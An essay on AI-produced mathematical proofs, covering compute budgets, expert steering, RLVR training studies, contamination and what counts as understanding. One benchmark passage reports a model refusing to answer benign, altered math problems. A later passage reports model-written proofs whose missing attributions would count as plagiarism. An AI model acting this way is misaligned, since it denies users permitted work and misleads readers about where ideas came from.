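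On the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed, the proof rates C4, a collaboration at the highest level of significance. The August failure and the November success fit the view that Alpöge's guidance was essential, but they fit equally well with the view that Claude had improved enough in three months to do most of the proof alone. Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), considers Alpöge perhaps more adept than anyone at proving new theorems with AI. He doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing, and assumes it is some of both.

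### Comparing the budgets

The companies have published token counts for only some of these runs. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried in September would cost 15 million dollars at GPT-6 Astra's public price of 50 dollars per million tokens. The table applies the same price to the other runs. These figures are not the companies' actual costs.

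| Run | Output tokens | Agents and time | Cost at 50 dollars per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical October result | 1 to 20 million (estimate) | One agent | 50 to 1,000 dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis, August (no proof) | 31 million | About 60 subagents, over a day and a half in the second session | 1,550 dollars |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 130 billion | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | 6.5 million dollars |
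| Euler, OpenAI | Not published | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | Unknown |
| Euler, Buckmaster and Alpöge | Not published | Almost a year | Unknown |
| Zero-free strip, October | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Not published | 41 days on Alpöge's timeline | Unknown |

The figure of 6.5 million dollars agrees with the estimate of several million that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine. The 130 billion tokens come to 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, about as many as a typical result in the October release used, but these agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages. The remaining 170 billion tokens went to other problems, including the other Millennium problems, for which OpenAI announced no solutions.

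The length of the November proof's Lean code gives a rough minimum for the number of tokens used. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines, at ten tokens a line, the final text alone took 170 million tokens, more than five times as many as the entire August attempt. Failed attempts and the working behind each step would add much more. But an ordinary program may have generated some of the lines.

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,200 times as many tokens as the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. By Gowers's measure, 12 bits of perfect advice could reduce a search by about that factor. Alpöge's choice of two ideas to combine may have saved even more searching. A list of 1,000 ideas contains about 500,000 pairs. If a model tried them in random order, at 31 million tokens a pair, finding the right one would take nearly 8 trillion tokens on average, about 60 times as many as the Navier–Stokes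 effort used.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Alpöge contributed. A good model wouldn't pick pairs at random, and it could drop most of them after a few thousand tokens. But the illustration shows why the missing token count matters. Without it, we can't tell whether expert steering let the November proof use less computing than an unguided search, or whether the proof took both an expert and an enormous amount of computing.

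### What a proper experiment would hold fixed

For the Riemann hypothesis, two of the four informative combinations are missing:

| | Encouragement only | Guidance from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The model of August | No proof after 31 million tokens | No published test |
| The model of November | No published test | Proof |

If the November model also found a proof with only encouragement and the same number of tokens, Alpöge's guidance would have been helpful but not necessary. If the August model found one after Alpöge told it which ideas to combine, the guidance would have mattered more than the newer model. A proof might also require both the newer model and the guidance. Each pairing of model and guidance would need several runs, since a single success or failure can be luck.

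A more general experiment would need many problems. It could use unpublished lemmas like First Proof's, provided that the steering experts don't know the proofs. The same model would attempt each problem both ways, which is possible because a fresh run remembers nothing of the earlier one. The two attempts would have to share:

- the exact version of the model and the harness
- the limit on tokens, including those spent on failed attempts
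- the tools and the literature available to the model
- what the model is told about whether the statement is true
- the checker, with reviewers who don't know which proofs had an expert's help

In the unguided attempts, the harness should send neutral messages as often as the expert sends mathematical ones, so that both kinds of run get equal chances to continue. The experimenters should also publish the expert's messages and working hours, since a week of a specialist's time is a resource, just as tokens are.

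If steering raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, an experiment with separate groups would need about 90 problems in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Trying the same problems with and without steering reduces that number, but ten problems would probably still be too few.

Such a test on the Riemann hypothesis itself has to use models from before the announcement, without web access, so that they can't have seen the proof. If Anthropic has kept the August and November versions of Claude, it can still fill in the two missing cells.

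## What training puts into the model

If Claude needed less help with the Riemann hypothesis in November than in August, the most likely reason is further training. Training can do in advance some of the searching that a search-and-verify setup does while working on a problem. Both rely on many attempts and an automatic check, but training uses the results to change the model, so that later attempts at other problems succeed more often.

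### How a model learns from a checker

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Researchers call the result the base model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR, then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, often eight.
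2. A program checks each solution and gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the above-average solutions become slightly more probable and the others slightly less so.
5. The changed model gets the next problem.

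If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, also divides these numbers by their standard deviation. If all eight solutions are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round.

In most of the mathematical experiments below, the program checks only the final answer, so it can reward a lucky guess. Rewarding only complete Lean proofs avoids this.

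### Fewer attempts for the same result

Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving some problem in one attempt from 0.001 to 0.05. For 95 percent coverage, the number of attempts N has to satisfy $(1-p)^N\le 0.05$, so

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The search would take 2,995 attempts before training and 59 after. If each attempt uses a million tokens, at 50 dollars per million, the cost falls from about 150,000 dollars to about 3,000. Most of the search now happens during training, which the developer pays for once, rather than in the harness.

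Training on this problem alone would probably not achieve that. At p = 0.001, eight attempts include a correct one only 0.8 percent of the time, so the model would rarely get a reward to learn from. The improvement has to come mainly from training on other problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation based on the number of steps in a solution. If a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 74 percent, it succeeds about once in 20.

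The model can practise the same steps on shorter problems. If a problem takes two steps and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each right, an attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, and eight attempts include at least one success 90 percent of the time. The frequent rewards on short problems can therefore help the model learn to find a long solution, if that solution uses the same kind of steps.

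### Base models with many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates ability or only makes existing ability easier to draw out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it only draws out existing ability. They compared open models before and after training, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six sets of mathematics problems. They measured coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

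The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every set of problems. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On problems from AIME, an American competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

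A base model could get such results by guessing, since many of the answers are numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where passing all the tests by luck is much harder.

A simple example shows how a base model can overtake a trained one when both get many attempts. Suppose method A solves 90 of 100 problems and method B solves only the other ten. A base model that picks each method half the time solves 50 problems on average with one attempt at each, and almost certainly all 100 with 100 attempts at each. Training rewards A nine times as often as B. If the trained model ends up picking A 99 percent of the time, it solves about 89 problems with one attempt at each, but only about 96 with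 100 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions, because it predicts their text well, as measured by perplexity. This evidence is weaker, because they sampled solutions to only two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If the base model gives a decisive step in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, perplexity is only about 1.4 percent higher than if it gave that step a probability of one. The test could therefore miss a rare idea.

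Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved a larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts allowed per problem. Evidently a model can learn new methods from outside, which matters for any company that trains on solutions by experts or by its own stronger models.

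### Gains that losses can hide

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the base model's lead is temporary and would disappear with longer training. They had left that question open. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, rejects the reply with a theorem that generalises the example of methods A and B. If the model picks method j with probability $w_j$, and that method solves problem x with probability $q_{xj}$, its chance of solving x is

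$$p_x=\sum_j w_jq_{xj}.$$

The probabilities $w_j$ add up to 1, so picking one method more often means picking another less often. If every method is the only one that solves some problem, any change that raises the average also lowers the chance of solving at least one problem.

The theorem is correct but doesn't settle the dispute, because it treats the $q_{xj}$ as fixed. It assumes that training can change only how often the model picks each method, not how well it carries the method out or which methods it has. The explanation based on more reliable steps is about the changes this assumption excludes. Liu also shows that the trade-off can disappear if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem.

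Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, studied which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. Some test problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in training. A larger number stopped being solvable later, so total coverage fell.

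A problem with no success in 256 attempts isn't necessarily beyond the base model. If each attempt has a 0.002 chance of success, all 256 fail about 60 percent of the time. In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a version of the method that still penalises wrong solutions when there are no right ones. On harder test sets, the trained model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The model had no correct solutions to imitate in those updates, so the gain presumably came from making its usual mistakes less likely, which made other approaches more likely.

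When training on the same problems continued from the fifth to the twentieth pass, the average single-attempt score on two test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Chen and colleagues then designed a method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. The method mostly prevented losses, with a clear gain only on the small AIME 2025 set, where it solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. On the three other test sets, its coverage at 256 attempts was at most 0.4 percentage points above the base model's.

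*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can make a model stop solving problems that the base model solves only rarely. The model may commit to a wrong approach before any of its few attempts produces a correct solution. The open problems a model can solve are likely to be ones it solves only rarely, so training that raises its average test score could make some of them harder for it to solve.

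### Problems just beyond the model's reach

The models in these studies were trained on enormous amounts of text before the experiments began, and nobody outside the companies that made them knows exactly what that text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. After reinforcement learning, they gave each model 128 attempts at every test problem and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

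On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but not coverage. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, also raised coverage on harder problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute had studied problems of different difficulty. Training seems to add ability when it uses problems that the model solves sometimes but not often.

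The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the pre-training data, and a small amount of relevant data can be enough. In another test, the researchers put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the new story when simple problems with that story made up 1 percent of the pre-training data, but not when they made up 0 or 0.1 percent.

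The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to saved copies of a model from different stages of pre-training. When applied directly to these copies, reinforcement learning improved both the single-attempt score and coverage at 32 attempts. When the model first learned from worked solutions, coverage rose during that step, then fell slightly during the reinforcement learning that followed.

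In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether a model that knows two skills can learn to combine them. One skill moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48215 into 82154 and then 12154. The test problems chained two to four such operations. The table gives the single-attempt success rate before and after reinforcement learning for three small models.

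| What the model had practised beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both skills separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both skills, and 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both skills, and 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models that had practised both skills separately carried out each one almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Only Gemma improved with reinforcement learning. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough to start the improvement.

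Results on more complicated tasks suggest limits to what training can add. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, it succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time on some combinations it had not seen, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost never. It still failed on new types of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new solution strategy. The base model had done unusually well on one such test, which involved matrices, but training removed that advantage.

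### When drawing out amounts to creating

Part of the dispute is over how many attempts to allow the model. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model could produce almost any proof, even without further training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. For an open problem, the realistic number depends on how much money is available to spend on attempts.

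Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and training again raises the reliability of each step from 50 to 74 percent. The chance of a complete proof rises from about one in a billion to about one in 8,400. At a million tokens per attempt and the same price as before, the cost of 95 percent coverage falls from about $160 billion to about $1.3 million. In practice, training created the ability to solve the problem, because nobody could have obtained the proof before, although in one sense it only drew out a proof that the base model could already produce.

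This calculation assumes that the model already attempts every step some of the time. If one step needs an idea that it never proposes, greater reliability on the other 29 doesn't help. The experiments with small models give better evidence that training makes a model more reliable on steps it already attempts than that it leads the model to invent new strategies. They don't settle what much larger models can learn, and the unit distance disproof combined known number theory in a way that specialists had not thought to try.

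### Answers the model has already read

A model can also solve a problem because its training text contained the answer. In October 2025, ChatGPT led Sawhney to the published solution of Erdős problem 339. He and Mark Sellke then used it to find published solutions to nine others and partial solutions to 11 more, Scientific American reports. These finds led to the mistaken announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly by finding existing work.

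A published solution may not mention the problem it solves. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved Erdős problem 1089. Feng and colleagues excluded their solution to problem 397 from their list of new results after finding almost the same question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A harness can record a web search, but a solution recalled from training leaves no such record. The model may also reproduce a proof without being able to identify its source.

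Researchers have several ways to reduce the risk of mistaking recall for discovery:

- They can use unpublished questions. The First Proof team also tried its questions on models beforehand to see whether the answers were in their training data. Even so, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer had overlooked a partial proof of his own question on an archived copy of his website.
- They can use problems that somebody solved only after the model's training data ended. This requires a reliable cutoff date, and a later round of training can make the date misleading.
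- They can leave out problems that an earlier model from the same developer solved. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Yao and colleagues had to exclude 25 of 40 solved problems for one of these reasons. The model had solved seven of the 40 without the literature, and four of those remained.
- They can examine the answers themselves. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model's sampled answers resemble one another more when the problem was in its reinforcement learning data. The test needs only the answers, but it doesn't show whether the model read a proof in pre-training.

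Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of background literature separately from access to the answer. In one condition, agents could search only material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the first of the solutions appeared. Compared with no literature at all, this helped in two of 14 test runs and hurt in three. Agents never solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but they solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with it, after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread. Evidently, the earlier attempts had not failed for lack of general background.

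Recalling a whole solution is different from recalling the results it uses. Nearly every new proof uses old theorems, and Claude's bound on the zeta zeros came from combining published work. In such cases the model's memory is part of its contribution, but we still need to explain how those results were chosen and combined.

### A better model or a better harness

Training and harnesses can produce some of the same gains, so it is hard to tell from a finished result which was responsible. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare different models using the same harness, and different harnesses on the same model. They built a harness for olympiad problems and ran it on three Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which Huang and Yang had run an earlier harness. An automatic grader with access to reference solutions scored the results on a set of 30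 problems.

| Harness | Model | Cost per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 371 dollars | 44% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 dollars | 55% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 6 dollars | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 31 dollars | 65% |

The new harness raised the score by 11 points with the same model, at about a ninth of the cost. Keeping the harness and switching to the newer Pro model added another 10 points and cost somewhat less. The small Flash model nearly matched the older Pro model at about a seventh of the cost. The researchers adapted the harness's prompts to the newer model, so the harness wasn't exactly the same, and with 30 problems, ten points is three problems.

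The new harness mainly improved the checking. In Huang and Yang's version, the model repeatedly revised a proof until a second copy of the model accepted it. That copy gave full marks five times in a row on 28 of the 30 problems, but most of these proofs were wrong, and human experts gave the system only 24 percent. Dang and colleagues instead take an uncertain claim out of a stalled proof and give it to fresh copies of the model, which don't see the persuasive but wrong argument around it. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it.

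Feng and colleagues compared two versions of Deep Think without tools. The January 2026 version matched the olympiad scores of the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the computing. Further training had therefore replaced most of the computing that the older model needed while it worked. The newer model still benefited from Aletheia's harness, with which it scored 95 percent on the same 30 problems, more than it reached alone at any amount of computing they tried.

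Some tools help only after training. Internet access alone didn't stop the model from inventing references, but it improved once the developers had trained it extensively to use search. Running Python code made little difference, apparently because the model already calculated well. So comparing a model with and without tools also tests how its developers trained it to use them.

A simple change to the harness can also affect how many problems an agent solves. Yao and colleagues ran the same agents on the same problems under two conditions. In one, a session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the harness resumed the session and told the agent how much of its three hours remained. Without access to the literature, GPT-6.1 Sol went from two solved problems to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four, while GLM-5.3 went from two to none. The messages contained no mathematics, so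 at least some agents had been stopping early on problems they could solve. This also suggests that Sumner's "keep going" may have helped Claude mainly by keeping it working.

In the AlphaProof Nexus experiment, by contrast, smaller models solved none of the nine Erdős problems that a stronger model solved with the same basic loop. A harness can make good use of occasional successes, but the model has to produce some.

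### Longer thinking

A model can also search within a single attempt by trying an approach, noticing an error and going back. Reinforcement learning can reward this without anyone writing rules for it, because attempts succeed more often when the model catches its own errors. Rejecting wrong steps early can save a model most of its search, whether an expert rejects them or the model does. Qu describes earlier experiments by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that already checked their work and backtracked improved more than others under the same training.

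The time models spend thinking rose from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes in about a year, according to the host of Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. OpenAI's model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its developers credit longer thinking, many copies working in parallel, and reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check automatically, but they don't say how much each contributed.

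More time didn't always help. The team used a lot of computing on the contest's sixth problem, but the model returned no answer. Deep Think's scores eventually levelled off, at a much lower accuracy on PhD-level exercises than on olympiad problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing alone would not be enough for research. Their January 2026 model did solve the sixth problem, with an extreme amount of computing and small changes to the prompt. By then the problem had been public for six months, so they don't treat this as a test on an unseen question.

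Long thinking also slows research on the models. Noam Brown, of the OpenAI team, explains that testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month. His colleague Alex Wei thought in 2025 that Millennium problems were "still very far away", but OpenAI had a proof for Navier–Stokes little more than a year later. OpenAI used both 10,000 agents and a newly trained model, so we can't tell from this result how much of the progress came from longer thinking.

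### What the companies haven't disclosed

The clearest experiments on training used models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders could run both the base and trained versions. They can't do this with the model behind OpenAI's October results, which remains internal. A large model trained for longer on better-chosen problems might gain abilities that the small ones didn't, or it might lose rare solutions as they did.

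The companies' methods may also differ from those in these experiments. OpenAI's olympiad team trained its model partly on tasks without an exact checker and declined to describe its techniques in detail. Dang and colleagues note that Google hadn't published how much computing Deep Think and Aletheia used on the olympiad problems. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance disproof had no training specifically for mathematics, but its general training may still have included many mathematical problems.

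The public also doesn't know which proofs, expert-written solutions or open problems were in these models' training data. If a company trained its model on a problem closely related to one the model later solved, the model may have learned the decisive method there. If the company used solutions from a stronger internal model, the method came from that model, and we still don't know where the stronger model got it. In the case of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, even the company can't rule out some influence.

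A company could answer much of this without releasing a model. It could run the base model, several intermediate versions and the final one on the same open problem, with the same harness and token budget, and publish how often each succeeded. It could also search its training data for the problem and the problems most like it. OpenAI has measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of compute, but without a comparison to the base model, those figures don't show what training added.

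## What the results show about understanding

Training can explain why a model needs fewer attempts or hints than its predecessor, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands mathematics. People who argue about this often mean different things by "understands". The word can stand for at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
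|---|---|
| It produces correct proofs | A known success rate on problems that somebody fixed in advance |
| It can explain why a result holds | Readers who study only its explanation can defend the result and solve related problems |
| It can carry an idea over to a changed problem | Success where the old answer or method no longer works |
| It spots its own errors | It finds real errors for the right reasons, reports them, and doesn't reject sound proofs |
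| It poses good questions | Specialists take up its questions without knowing where they came from |

An old puzzle shows the difference between proving a result and explaining it. Two opposite corners are removed from an 8 × 8 chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying on two neighbouring squares. A program can try every arrangement and report that none works. A person may notice that every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't fit. Both methods prove that the task is impossible, but the colouring also explains why. The same argument works on a 100 × 100 board, where the program would have to start again and could not finish in any practical time.

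### Correct proofs and new ideas

The evidence is strongest for the ability to write correct proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports four AI systems' results in First Proof's second round. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system wrote a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Success rates on open problems are much lower. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 14.0 percent judged solved, while full-size open models reached 5.5 to 6.7 percent. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) allowed each model 300 dollars per problem on 68 open Erdős problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. Bloom had chosen those 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty,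 so the lower score doesn't conflict with the higher ones.

A correct proof may contain nothing new. Early in 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who had contributed a question to First Proof's first round, doubted that models could go beyond such proofs. According to heise online's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?*, he was impressed by how well models strung together known arguments and calculations. But he compared their attempts at research to the work of a bad student who knows roughly where to start and finish but not how to get from one to the other. He had seen no plausible example of a model producing "a truly new idea or a fundamentally new concept".

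The unit distance disproof came three months later, by a route that Will Sawin doubts a mathematician would have reached in small steps. In August, James Maynard said the bound on the zeta zeros seemed to contain the new idea the problem had needed. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) adds that for three of the ten problems in First Proof's second round, a model's argument differed from the known solution. Hairer's doubt about new ideas is now hard to maintain unless a new combination of known results doesn't count as an idea, a standard that would also exclude much good human work.

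His doubt about new concepts has held up better. The unit distance proof relies on a theorem from 1964, and nobody has yet found a new concept in the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) relays a postulate that automatic provers will fail on most theorems whose proofs depend on abstraction and building theories. They would instead extend existing theories, as the program Stockfish extends human chess theory. By that classification, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run resembled Stockfish and not AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The comparison is fair, because the proof relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. It connects several existing theories, and it is so long that nobody can yet say whether it also contains a new one.

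Hairer has since considered how people should write with these tools. Jiang and colleagues summarise his practice as checking a model's output adversarially, tracing its sources, rewriting it in the author's own words, and disclosing any AI use that affects the mathematics. Disclosing such use only makes sense if a model can contribute to the mathematics.

Models also seem to have their own habits in choosing mathematical tools. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the references in AI and human proofs. The references in different AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in human proofs, across repeated runs and different models. Such habits could help on problems where human habits have failed, but they also mean that many agents, or models from rival companies, may explore less varied ideas than their number suggests.

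### Explaining why a theorem is true

After Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading all 17 million lines of Lean would take more than 13 working years. The written draft is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it was over 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

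Some people wouldn't call such a file a proof. Cutts recalls that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg was asked a year earlier about a hypothetical giant Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said he just wouldn't care that it existed. De Toffoli and Duede give the philosophical argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that for most of history, proving a theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then build on those ideas and check the proof for themselves. A machine can check a formal proof even if no one can follow it. Mathematicians have widely regarded formal proof as the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the wave of AI formalizations may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

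They are right that a proof can give certainty without insight. Anyone who reruns the Lean check no longer has to take Alpöge's word for the theorem, but still doesn't learn why it is true. However, their argument is about what readers gain from a proof. It doesn't show what Claude could explain, since 17 million lines of code would look much the same whether Claude had good reasons for the main steps or stumbled on them. The argument also fits some other AI results less well. Specialists read, simplified and improved the unit distance proof, and several found explanations for the Jacobian counterexample within weeks.

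People's first proofs can be unenlightening too. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Évariste Galois's framework transformed algebra. Mathematicians don't take this as evidence that Abel didn't understand equations.

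Tao is more interested in what happens after a proof is found. In his account, mathematicians generate a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, digest it, and finally work it into the standard theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than anyone can absorb them. He would treat a proof that no person can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean accepts it. His test for publication is whether the authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on the result.

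This is a standard for mathematicians, and Tao deliberately sets aside the question of what AI can do. But he does assess how well models explain. Their writing has nearly perfect spelling and grammar, but it tends to spend too long on trivial points and too little on the new part of an argument, or even obscures it. It often leaves out how a result relates to earlier work. Tao also warns against too much polish. In a human paper, readers can see where the author struggled from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and those signals can be missing from smooth AI text.

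Attribution is also part of explanation, because it tells readers which ideas are new. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* reports that the attribution failures in several solutions from First Proof's second round would have counted as plagiarism if a person had submitted the work.

The Riemann hypothesis is becoming a large test of how well models can explain mathematics. McBurnett lists what happened in the ten days after the announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page exposition and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to produce a 73-page account that lists the steps it leaves unverified.

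These texts were not available when Buzzard spoke, and his remark may soon be out of date. But their existence alone doesn't show that they explain anything. A better test would be to give specialists only the exposition and see whether they can deliver Tao's talk or prove a variant of the theorem.

### Changed problems

In the chessboard puzzle, if one black and one white square are removed instead of two opposite corners, equal numbers of each colour remain and dominoes can always cover the board. The proof uses a closed path that visits each of the 64 squares once, moving between neighbouring squares. Colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover exactly. Someone who had only memorised that the puzzle is impossible with two squares missing would get this version wrong.

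Researchers have tested models on problems changed in both superficial and deeper ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of competition problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 53 percent for Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Qwen3-30B, both open models, while most of the leading closed models held up well. Claude 4.6 Opus, a closed model, fell by 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to answer rather than because it reasoned badly. A lower score alone therefore does not show a lack of understanding.

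*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) makes the same point about GSM-Symbolic, a test with altered versions of school word problems. Earlier researchers took models' lower scores on these versions as a sign of pattern matching. The paper found that the models failed for different reasons. Some had trouble with arithmetic on the larger numbers, and one failed when it also had to follow an unfamiliar format. Repetition of learned patterns remained as the explanation for only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B.

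MATH-Perturb gives each competition problem an easy variant, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which needs a different method. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) used 115 such problems to compare the heuristics, or general problem-solving moves, used by six models. All six did worse on the hard variants, with Qwen3-8B falling from 94 percent on the easy ones to 84 percent. But the models also changed their mix of heuristics more on the hard variants than on the easy ones, even in the opening steps. They were evidently adapting to the new problem, at least in part, though a different mix isn't necessarily better.

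These are all school or competition problems, and most of the models are small. The evidence from research mathematics is limited to individual cases. GPT-5 Pro adapted the finished proof about Nesterov's method from continuous motion to discrete steps. McBurnett also reports that the company Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. In both cases, the system had a complete proof to adapt.

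An experiment could test separately whether a model can apply an idea and whether it can find one. Suppose a mouse has to eat all 27 small cubes of a cheese cube, always moving to a neighbouring cube. Can it start at a corner and finish in the centre? If you colour the small cubes alternately, 14 share the corners' colour and 13 share the centre's. The mouse alternates between the colours, so a path through all 27 must end on the corners' colour and cannot end in the centre. Researchers could give the model the chessboard proof as an analogy in some runs and only the question in others. If the model solved the problem only with the analogy, it could apply the idea but not find it. The puzzle is too well known for a fair test, so researchers would need new pairs of problems.

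### Inventing a training method

Mathematical ability might also carry over to other kinds of research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way to train language models. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Fable 5 had helped find the Jacobian counterexample.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The researchers compared each model's result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

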